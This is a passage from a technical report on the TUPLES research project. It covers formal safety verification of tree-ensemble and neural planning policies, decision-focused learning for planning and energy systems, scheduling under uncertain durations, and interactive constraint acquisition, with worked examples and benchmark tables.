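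PPA had mixed results against nuXmv. It did better in Blocksworld and most of the Transport problems. In Beluga and a version of Transport with an additional input variable, the two performed about equally when the policy could pick any action, but some nuXmv algorithms beat PPA when the policy was limited to possible actions. On Turtlebot, nuXmv ran out of time or memory in every case.

According to the final report summary on CORDIS, the project's two algorithms for verifying sequences of decisions achieve speed-ups of two to five orders of magnitude. The summary doesn't specify the baseline, and the nuXmv results show that the speed-ups can't hold against every alternative. The summary also reports that tree ensembles can be over three orders of magnitude faster to verify than neural networks.

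A safety proof for a tree ensemble also does not apply to the neural network that the ensemble imitates. One of the Turtlebot teacher networks was unsafe, but the trees trained on it were safe because they turned away at the last step instead of driving into the wall. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence, since nothing in the training was designed to make the trees differ from their teacher.

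### Decision diagrams and probabilities

Two papers from 2026 extend this work. Neither appears to be part of TUPLES, because their acknowledgements list only grants from the German Research Foundation.

Schubert and Höller use exact sets of states instead of the groups, and represent them as binary decision diagrams. Each diagram is a flowchart of yes/no questions about the bits that encode a state, and it can describe a huge set without listing its members. Starting with the set of all start states, the program repeatedly adds every state that the policy can reach in one more step. It stops when the set includes an unsafe state or when a step adds no new states. Because the sets are exact, there are no spurious paths to remove.

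Working out the policy's choice for every state in advance was often the slowest part. The best version does so only for the states that the search has just reached. It solved 27 of the 30 tree-ensemble problems with whole-number variables, while PPA solved 26. The bigger difference was in speed, as these examples show:

| Problem and policy | Decision diagrams | PPA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 4 blocks, boosted trees, ignoring move costs | 3 s | 2 s |
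| Blocksworld, 6 blocks, random forest, using move costs | 12 s | 2,118 s |
| Blocksworld, 8 blocks, random forest, using move costs | 10 s | No result |
| Blocksworld, 8 blocks, boosted trees, ignoring move costs | 1,459 s | 12,140 s |
| Transport, boosted trees | 2 s | 1,075 s |
| Transport, random forest | No result | No result |
| Beluga, largest version, random forest | 4 s | 26 s |

Slower variants of the diagram method solved two of the three remaining problems, including the Transport one in the table. The comparison did not include nuXmv or Turtlebot, which has real-valued variables.

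The other paper, *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026), includes the probabilities that the non-deterministic models leave out. It computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching an unsafe state, assuming the worst start state and the worst way of resolving any choices that have no assigned probabilities.

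A counterexample is now a set of paths whose combined probability exceeds the permitted limit. Suppose the limit is 0.10 and PPA finds two unsafe paths, each with probability 0.06, for a total of 0.12. If the paths are possible only from different start states, neither start state has a risk above 0.06, and PPA has to refine the groups to separate the two start states.

The method finished analyzing 16 of 32 benchmark instances. For one policy with four blocks, it bounded the probability of reaching an unsafe state between 0.25 and 0.27. In ten of the 16 completed cases, the lower bound was at least 0.95, so the policy was almost certain to fail in the worst case. On another ten instances, all sliding-tile or Transport problems, the bounds were still 0.1 and 1 when time or memory ran out, which is not very informative. Existing probabilistic model checkers together solved only one instance.

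### Checking a single prediction

PPA depends on correct answers about individual decisions, which are harder to get when a policy has several actions. Earlier tools for tree ensembles could compare only two classes, so they split problems with more classes into two-way comparisons. *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024) shows that doing this naively can give incorrect results.

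An invented example shows one way it can go wrong. A policy normally sends a part, and the question is whether a small change in the input could make it unload. For some nearby input the scores are 5 for "send", 6 for "unload" and 7 for "wait". A comparison of "send" with "unload" suggests that the policy would unload, but in fact it would wait. The correct test compares "unload" with the best of all the other actions:

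$$\max_{x}\Big[T_{\text{unload}}(x)-\max_{a\ne\text{unload}}T_a(x)\Big]>0$$

where $T_a(x)$ is the total score of action $a$ and $x$ ranges over the permitted inputs. Veritas solves this form of the problem when it answers PPA's queries. CORDIS calls the project's method the first correct multi-class verification for tree ensembles, whereas Devos and colleagues describe it as an approximate heuristic. "Correct" therefore probably refers to the question it poses and not to a guarantee of finding the exact optimum.

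There are theoretical reasons to expect that proving safety is hard for neural networks. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023), Marro and Lombardi proved that finding a small change to the input that fools a classifier made of ReLU neurons is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Training a classifier so that no such change exists is harder still under standard assumptions, even for a single example. The trainer must find network weights for which every possible change fails, whereas an attacker needs only one change that works.

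The advantage shifts to the defender if the system checks each input for robustness when it arrives. The defender's task is then NP-hard, but the attacker's is harder. These are worst-case results, so a particular network may still be easy to check.

One way around the difficulty is to design the network so that it is easy to check. Francobaldi and Lombardi do this in *SMLE* (2025), short for "Safe Machine Learning via Embedded Overapproximation", by building in simple bounds that limit what the network's complicated part can produce. The properties they check have the form "if the input is in this region, the output must satisfy this condition". A verifier only has to check that everything within the bounds satisfies the property, so the computation needed depends little on the size of the complicated part. During training, the program searches for violations and adjusts the network until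 none remain.

Suppose a network predicts how many racks a delivery will need, and the prediction must never exceed ten. If the network's built-in upper bound never exceeds ten, neither does the prediction, even for inputs unlike any in the training data. If the bounds are too loose, the check can reject a network whose predictions would all have been acceptable. Like a robustness check, the guarantee covers only one prediction at a time.

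### What the proof takes for granted

PPA needs a symbolic model of what each action does to follow a policy over many steps. Mazouni and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the need for access to the network's internals. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* by Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) does not include PPA in its comparison of tools, but it makes the same criticism of the field, that most methods assume the dynamics are known or closely approximated, whereas real systems face disturbances and changing conditions.

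Jain and colleagues partly address the mismatch between a model and the environment it represents. The Turtlebot's sensor readings change in a way that their modelling language cannot express exactly, so their model allows a range of readings that includes the real one. A policy that is safe in the model is then safe in the environment the model covers, though the analysis also raises some false alarms. The Beluga model similarly allows any order of arrival and any next request from the factory, so its proofs do not depend on a forecast. But they do not cover a rack breaking down unless someone has included that possibility in the model.

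Marzari and colleagues describe tools that check single decisions without a model of the environment. These tools are the most mature and scale best, but they cannot detect harm that builds up over several steps. Another approach monitors the policy while it runs and blocks unsafe actions, but it also requires assumptions about how the system behaves. The need for a model is therefore a general problem for safety over time, and PPA has the advantage of making the model explicit, so engineers can inspect it.

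A verifier also cannot check whether the stated property is the right one. The unsafe condition in Beluga reflects a practical guideline to keep one rack free for parts that arrive out of schedule. A proof that the policy follows this guideline does not cover late deliveries or damaged parts. Engineers can add further properties, but they must first identify each one, and each needs its own proof.

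## Handling uncertain data and hard constraints

The proofs in the previous section start from a complete model. In practice, planners often must decide before they know how long a job will take or how much electricity customers will need, and some of the rules are known only to the people who plan by hand. TUPLES researchers developed ways to learn both the missing numbers and rules. They mostly tested the robustness of the resulting decisions in experiments instead of proving it, and many of the experiments used artificial data.

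### Accurate predictions and good decisions

Suppose a truck can take route A, which costs 10, or route B, which costs 11. Two predictors estimate these costs, and the truck takes the route with the lower estimate.

| | Route A | Route B | Route taken | Mean squared error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 10 | 11 | | | |
| Predictor 1 | 11 | 10 | B | 1 | 1 |
| Predictor 2 | 15 | 20 | A | 53 | 0 |

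Regret here means the extra cost of the chosen route compared with the best one, whereas in RARE it compared success rates. Predictor 1's predictions are nearly right but lead to the worse route. Ordinary training still favours it because that training minimises prediction error. Decision-focused learning minimises regret, so it favours Predictor 2, whose predictions are far off but lead to the better route.

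Regret is difficult to use as a training loss because training usually relies on the slope of the loss, which shows whether a small change to a prediction would help. If Predictor 1 lowers its estimate for A from 11 to 10.9, the truck still takes B and the regret is still 1. Regret changes only when the order of the two estimates changes, so its slope is zero almost everywhere.

Mandi, Höller and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Focused Learning to Predict Action Costs for Planning*, were the first to apply decision-focused learning to planning. They write regret as

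$$\text{regret}(\hat C,C)=C^\top n^*(\hat C)-C^\top n^*(C)$$

where $C$ lists the true cost of each action, $\hat C$ lists the predicted costs, and $n^*$ counts how often each action occurs in the cheapest plan for the given costs. For training, they replace regret with SPO+, an upper bound on it that Elmachtoub and Grigas developed for other optimisation problems. Its slope is

$$2\big(n^*(C)-n^*(2\hat C-C)\big)$$

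To compute the slope, the planner solves the problem with the distorted costs $2\hat C-C$. For Predictor 1, these are 12 for A and 9 for B, so the planner picks B, although the best plan uses A. The slope is therefore 2 for A and −2 for B, so training lowers the estimate for A and raises the one for B. Training stops once the estimate for A is more than 0.5 below the estimate for B, which is half the true difference. Predictor 2 already meets this condition, so training doesn't change its estimates.

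### Costs that planners cannot handle

A distorted cost is negative whenever the prediction is less than half the true cost. Planners do not accept negative costs, because repeating an action could then lower a plan's total cost indefinitely. Mandi and colleagues tried two fixes: setting negative costs to zero, which erases the differences between them, and adding the same amount to every cost so that none is negative. They also tried a penalty that pushes up any prediction below half the true cost. With the penalty, both fixes gave lower regret than ordinary training on all nine of the smaller test problems. Without it, setting negative costs to zero did worse than ordinary training on all nine, and adding the same amount to every cost did worse on four.

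Adding the same amount to every action also makes plans with more actions look worse. Mandi and colleagues checked the second fix on a grid where every route has the same number of steps, so they could not have seen this effect.

The larger problems were versions of Transport, in which trucks deliver packages, and Rovers, in which vehicles on Mars collect data. The table shows regret as a percentage of the best plan's cost, with the training time in brackets.

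| Problem | Trained on prediction error | Trained on decisions | Trained on decisions, with stored plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, 3 packages, 1 truck | 5.84% (350 s) | 4.19% (4,800 s) | 4.70% (1,050 s) |
| Transport, 2 packages, 2 trucks | 14.15% (350 s) | 11.40% (9,050 s) | 11.07% (1,550 s) |
| Transport, 1 package, larger grid | 12.99% (100 s) | 12.16% (3,650 s) | 12.07% (800 s) |
| Rovers, first version | 2.69% (250 s) | 2.30% (9,300 s) | 2.29% (2,000 s) |
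| Rovers, second version | 2.95% (300 s) | 2.81% (10,300 s) | 2.92% (2,300 s) |

For the last column, the program called the planner for only 20% of the training cases and otherwise took the lowest-cost plan from a list of earlier plans. This kept most of the benefit. Quick approximate planners usually led to higher regret than ordinary training.

### When a wrong prediction breaks a constraint

SPO+ works when the unknown numbers are costs that add up. But if a factory underestimates demand, its production plan may fail to meet the orders. *Score Function Gradient Estimation to Widen the Applicability of Decision-Focused Learning* (Silvestri, Berden and colleagues, 2023) therefore includes in the regret the cost of correcting the decision, such as buying the missing goods elsewhere.

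Their training method treats the solver as a black box. The program draws a random value from a bell curve centred on the prediction, runs the solver with that value and records the loss. It then uses the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[L(\hat y,y)]=\mathbb E\big[L(\hat y,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\hat y)\big]$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\hat y$ the drawn value, $y$ the true value, and $\theta$ the centre and width of the bell curve $p_\theta$. The right-hand side needs the size of the loss but not its slope, so the solver can be of any kind.

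In the two-route example, suppose the estimate for B stays at 10 and the estimate for A is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 11 and standard deviation 1. The truck takes B whenever the draw is above 10, which happens about 84% of the time, so the average regret is 0.84. Lowering the mean reduces the average regret, at first by about 0.24 per unit, so training can use this gradient. Silvestri and colleagues found that one draw per training case was usually enough. After training, the solver receives only the mean.

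Compared with ordinary training, this method reduced relative regret from 211 to 116 on a production problem with a non-linear cost, but raised the mean squared error from 21 to 40. In another test, a factory chose production batches to cover uncertain demand. At the highest penalty for shortfalls, relative regret fell from 22.4 to 7.1, and the share of decisions that needed correcting fell from 98% to 54%.

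But lower regret does not always mean fewer broken constraints. In a task of packing 50 items of uncertain weight, regret fell from 0.32 to 0.18 at a medium penalty, but the share of decisions that needed correcting rose from 93% to 99%. The method assigns a penalty to violations, which suits a shortage of goods better than a limit that protects people.

The black-box method is also slow to train. On a packing problem that SPO+ can also handle, the black-box method took about 150 passes through the data, while SPO+ took about 40 and reached a lower regret. The experiments used artificial data and simple linear predictors that could not fit the data exactly, which is the case where decision-focused learning can help most.

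### Energy planning over a whole day

Silvestri, De Filippo and colleagues (2024), in *UNIFY*, deal with repeated decisions by dividing the policy into two parts:

$$\pi(x;\theta)=g\big(x,h(x;\theta)\big)$$

The learned model $h$ uses the current data $x$ to set some parameters of an optimisation problem, and the solver $g$ finds the best decision that satisfies the constraints. Reinforcement learning trains $h$ on the cost of the final decisions, with the solver as part of the environment.

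The main example for UNIFY is an energy system with generators, a grid connection and a storage unit. Every 15 minutes, a solver sets the power flows so that supply equals demand at the lowest immediate cost. Without UNIFY, the solver never charges the storage, because using or selling energy now is always cheaper than saving it. UNIFY adds an artificial cost or reward for storage. Suppose electricity costs 20 cents per unit now and will cost 50 this evening. With an artificial reward of 30 cents per stored unit, the cheapest immediate solution includes buying electricity and storing it. The constraints stay the same, so supply still equals demand.

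Silvestri and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated days of 96 decisions each, adding random forecast errors to profiles from an existing dataset. Compared with a plan made with perfect knowledge of the day, the average cost was 0.2% higher when the model set all the rewards in advance and 0.4% higher when it updated them at every step. The best earlier method was similar, at 0.3% higher. Reinforcement learning that chose the power flows directly cost about 12% more than the perfect-knowledge plan, even with a safety layer that replaced each forbidden choice with the nearest permitted one. Training UNIFY took about six minutes.

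The solver guarantees only that each step meets its own constraints, so a series of permitted decisions could still break a limit that applies to the whole day, or lead to a point where no permitted decision is left. *Dealing with Long-Term Constraints in a Hybrid Learning and Optimization Method*, Chinellato's master's thesis from Bologna, extends UNIFY to constraints of this kind.

For the project's energy use case, CORDIS reports a planner that decides which generating units to run and when. Training it doesn't require access to the solver's inner workings, and the researchers applied this training method to Optit's own planner and to simplified ones.

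### The speed of UNIFY and the price of training

According to CORDIS, the multi-stage method matches the solution quality of scenario-based optimisation and is two orders of magnitude faster. That comparison comes from a different experiment in the UNIFY paper, one with a single production decision instead of 96. In that experiment, a factory chooses among 1,000 possible batches to meet unknown demand for 200 products, then buys any missing products at a high price.

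Scenario-based optimisation draws many possible demands and looks for the plan with the lowest average cost across them. UNIFY instead learns to choose a single set of artificial demands that leads the solver to a low-cost plan.

| Method | Cost relative to the best plan in hindsight | Running time relative to UNIFY |
|---|---|---|
| UNIFY | 1.97 | 1 |
| 30 scenarios | 2.09 | 99 |
| 50 scenarios | 1.89 | 268 |
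| 100 scenarios | 1.77 | 1,053 |

UNIFY therefore matched the quality of plans made with 30 to 50 scenarios, and it was faster at that level of quality. With 100 scenarios, the plans cost about 10% less than UNIFY's. The scenarios in these tests came from the correct type of probability distribution. In the similar comparison by Silvestri, Berden and colleagues, they came from the wrong type, and even 75 or 100 scenarios gave worse results than decision-focused learning when the penalties were high.

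The running times exclude training, which took 10,000 rounds of 100 cases, or about a million solver runs. Each decision saves about as much time as 267 solver runs compared with using 50 scenarios. Counting solver time alone, the savings would match the training time after roughly 3,700 decisions, or ten years of daily plans. Training may still be worthwhile if each decision has to be ready within minutes. CORDIS's mid-term report said the scalability of training still needed improvement, and the UNIFY paper also lists this as a priority for future work.

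The UNIFY paper stated in 2024 that no existing decision-focused method could handle more than two decision stages. Later papers address this problem, including *Decision-Focused Learning for Multistage Stochastic Programs* (2026), which applies decision-focused learning to scheduling power network repairs.

### Schedules with uncertain durations

In a resource-constrained project scheduling problem, some tasks must finish before others can start, and tasks share a limited number of workers or machines. The usual aim is to minimise the makespan, the time until the last task ends. Planning with average durations tends to underestimate the makespan. If two parallel tasks each take either 5 or 15 days with equal probability, each takes 10 days on average. But at least one takes 15 days in three cases out of four, so the average makespan is 12.5 days.

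Teichteil-Königsbuch, Povéda and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Robust Resource-Constrained Scheduling with Graph Neural Networks*, trained a graph neural network to imitate a constraint solver's schedules. This type of network passes information along the links between items, which suits tasks that depend on one another. Its schedules may break constraints, for example by giving a worker two jobs at once. The program therefore keeps only the order of the tasks and passes it to a standard scheduling procedure, which starts each task as soon as the constraints allow. The final schedule meets the constraints even if the order is poor, though it may take longer.

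The SERENE system considers many scenarios with different task durations and selects the next tasks to start to minimise the average makespan. In experiments, it achieved a shorter average makespan than algorithms that repeatedly rescheduled using the best-case, worst-case or average durations. Because SERENE minimises the average, a long delay is still possible in an unlucky case.

In *Solving scheduling problems with Constraint Programming and Graph Neural Networks*, Teichteil-Koenigsbuch and Fargier (2023) add a graph neural network to constraint programming to get faster responses, with aircraft manufacturing as the intended application. Verhaeghe, Cappart, Pesant and Quimper (2024) use a similar network to learn additional rules about which tasks should precede others. Infantes, Roussel and colleagues (2025) address uncertain task durations in *Learning to Solve Resource-Constrained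 Project Scheduling Problems with Duration Uncertainty*.

### Learning constraints by asking questions

A constraint satisfaction problem consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and constraints on which values can go together. Writing the constraints takes expertise. In constraint acquisition, a program works them out by showing a user example solutions and asking whether they are acceptable.

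The program starts with a list of candidate constraints. Suppose a supervisor has to assign three tasks to Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday. Tasks 1 and 2 need the same crew, so they cannot share a day, but the program is not given this constraint. Its candidates are 1≠2, 1≠3 and 2≠3, where 1≠2 means that tasks 1 and 2 must be on different days.

1. The program asks whether all three tasks can be on Monday, which breaks all three candidates. The supervisor says no, so at least one candidate is a real constraint.
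2. It asks about tasks 1 and 2 alone, both on Monday. The answer is no, so the program adds 1≠2 to the model.
3. It asks about tasks 1 and 3 on Monday and task 2 on Tuesday. The answer is yes, so it deletes 1≠3.
4. It asks about task 1 on Monday and tasks 2 and 3 on Tuesday. The answer is yes, so it deletes 2≠3. No candidates are left, and the program stops.

With a hint that 1≠2 was likely, the program could have first asked about a schedule with tasks 1 and 2 on Monday and task 3 on Tuesday. A "no" would have identified the constraint and saved a question.

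Tsouros, Berden and Guns (2023), in *Learning to Learn in Interactive Constraint Acquisition*, get such hints from a classifier. It learns from the constraints that the program has already confirmed or deleted, using features such as the type of relation and whether the variables lie in the same row or column of a table. In a Sudoku, for example, it can pick up the pattern that cells in the same row must differ. The program retrains the classifier before each new round of questions and looks for the example with the highest score:

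$$\sum_{c\ \text{broken}}\Big(1-|\Gamma|\cdot\big[P(c)\ge 1/\log|Y|\big]\Big)$$

The sum covers the candidates $c$ that the example breaks. $P(c)$ is the estimated probability that $c$ is real, $|\Gamma|$ is the number of relation types, $|Y|$ is the number of variables under consideration, and the square brackets equal 1 if the condition inside them holds and 0 otherwise. With six relation types, breaking an unlikely candidate adds 1 point and breaking a likely one subtracts 5. The program therefore searches for examples that break many unlikely candidates, since a "yes" deletes them all at once. If an example has to break likely candidates, the program keeps their number low, so that the constraint behind a "no" is easy to find.

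An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (2023), used probabilities based on simple counts to guide only the opening question of each round. The newer method also guides the follow-up questions that identify the variables and the relation. It reduced the number of questions by up to 72% compared with the best previous methods. A bad prediction from the classifier wastes questions but does not put a wrong constraint in the model, because only the user's answers confirm or delete candidate constraints.

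### Wrong answers and missing candidates

Wrong answers from the user do more damage. Suppose the supervisor mistakenly says yes to question 2. The program deletes the real constraint, 1≠2, and looks for another explanation for the first "no". It asks about tasks 1 and 3, and the supervisor correctly answers that they can share a day. The program then wrongly concludes that the constraint must be 2≠3. The basic procedure never returns to a deleted candidate, so the solver can now assign the crew to tasks 1 and 2 on the same day.

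Learning from existing examples does not avoid this problem. *Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition* lists several methods that learn this way and says that none is robust to wrongly labelled examples. CORDIS lists a project report on robust constraint acquisition. *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* (Balafas, Tsouros and colleagues, 2025) uses further questions to deal with learned constraints that fit the examples too closely.

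The list of candidate constraints can also be too narrow. Suppose any two of three tasks can share a day but all three cannot, and the list contains only constraints on pairs. If the program first asks whether all three can go on Monday, the supervisor says no, but then accepts every pair. No combination of candidates fits these answers. *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (2021) calls this a collapse, which at least shows that the list is missing a constraint.

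A different order of questions can hide the failure. If the program first asks about each pair of tasks, with the third task on another day, three "yes" answers delete every candidate. It then stops with no constraints, without asking whether all three tasks can be on the same day. Even if every answer is correct, the program can't learn the right constraints when its list of candidates lacks them.

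### Repairing a schedule at Airbus

*Modeling and Explaining an Industrial Workforce Allocation and Scheduling Problem* (Bleukx, Boumazouza and colleagues, 2025) examines a manufacturing problem at Airbus where the rules are explicit and the difficulty is deciding what to do when they can no longer all be satisfied. It won the best application paper award at CP 2025. According to CORDIS, the related demonstrator assigns workers and schedules their tasks using several kinds of solver and learned guidance. It can also generate disruptions and explain the conflicts they cause.

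The explanations build on minimal unsatisfiable subsets, which are groups of constraints that cannot all hold together, although the rest can hold if any one is dropped. Suppose two jobs are due by noon, each needs two inspectors for the whole morning, and one of the four inspectors on duty calls in sick. The subset then contains only the two jobs' staffing needs, their deadlines and the limit of three inspectors, even if the schedule has hundreds of other constraints.

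The project's software can find such conflicts, suggest ways to resolve them and explain the reasoning step by step. In the example, the supervisor could postpone one job or call in another inspector. Letting one inspector do the work of two would also remove the conflict, so the software must be told which constraints it can never relax.
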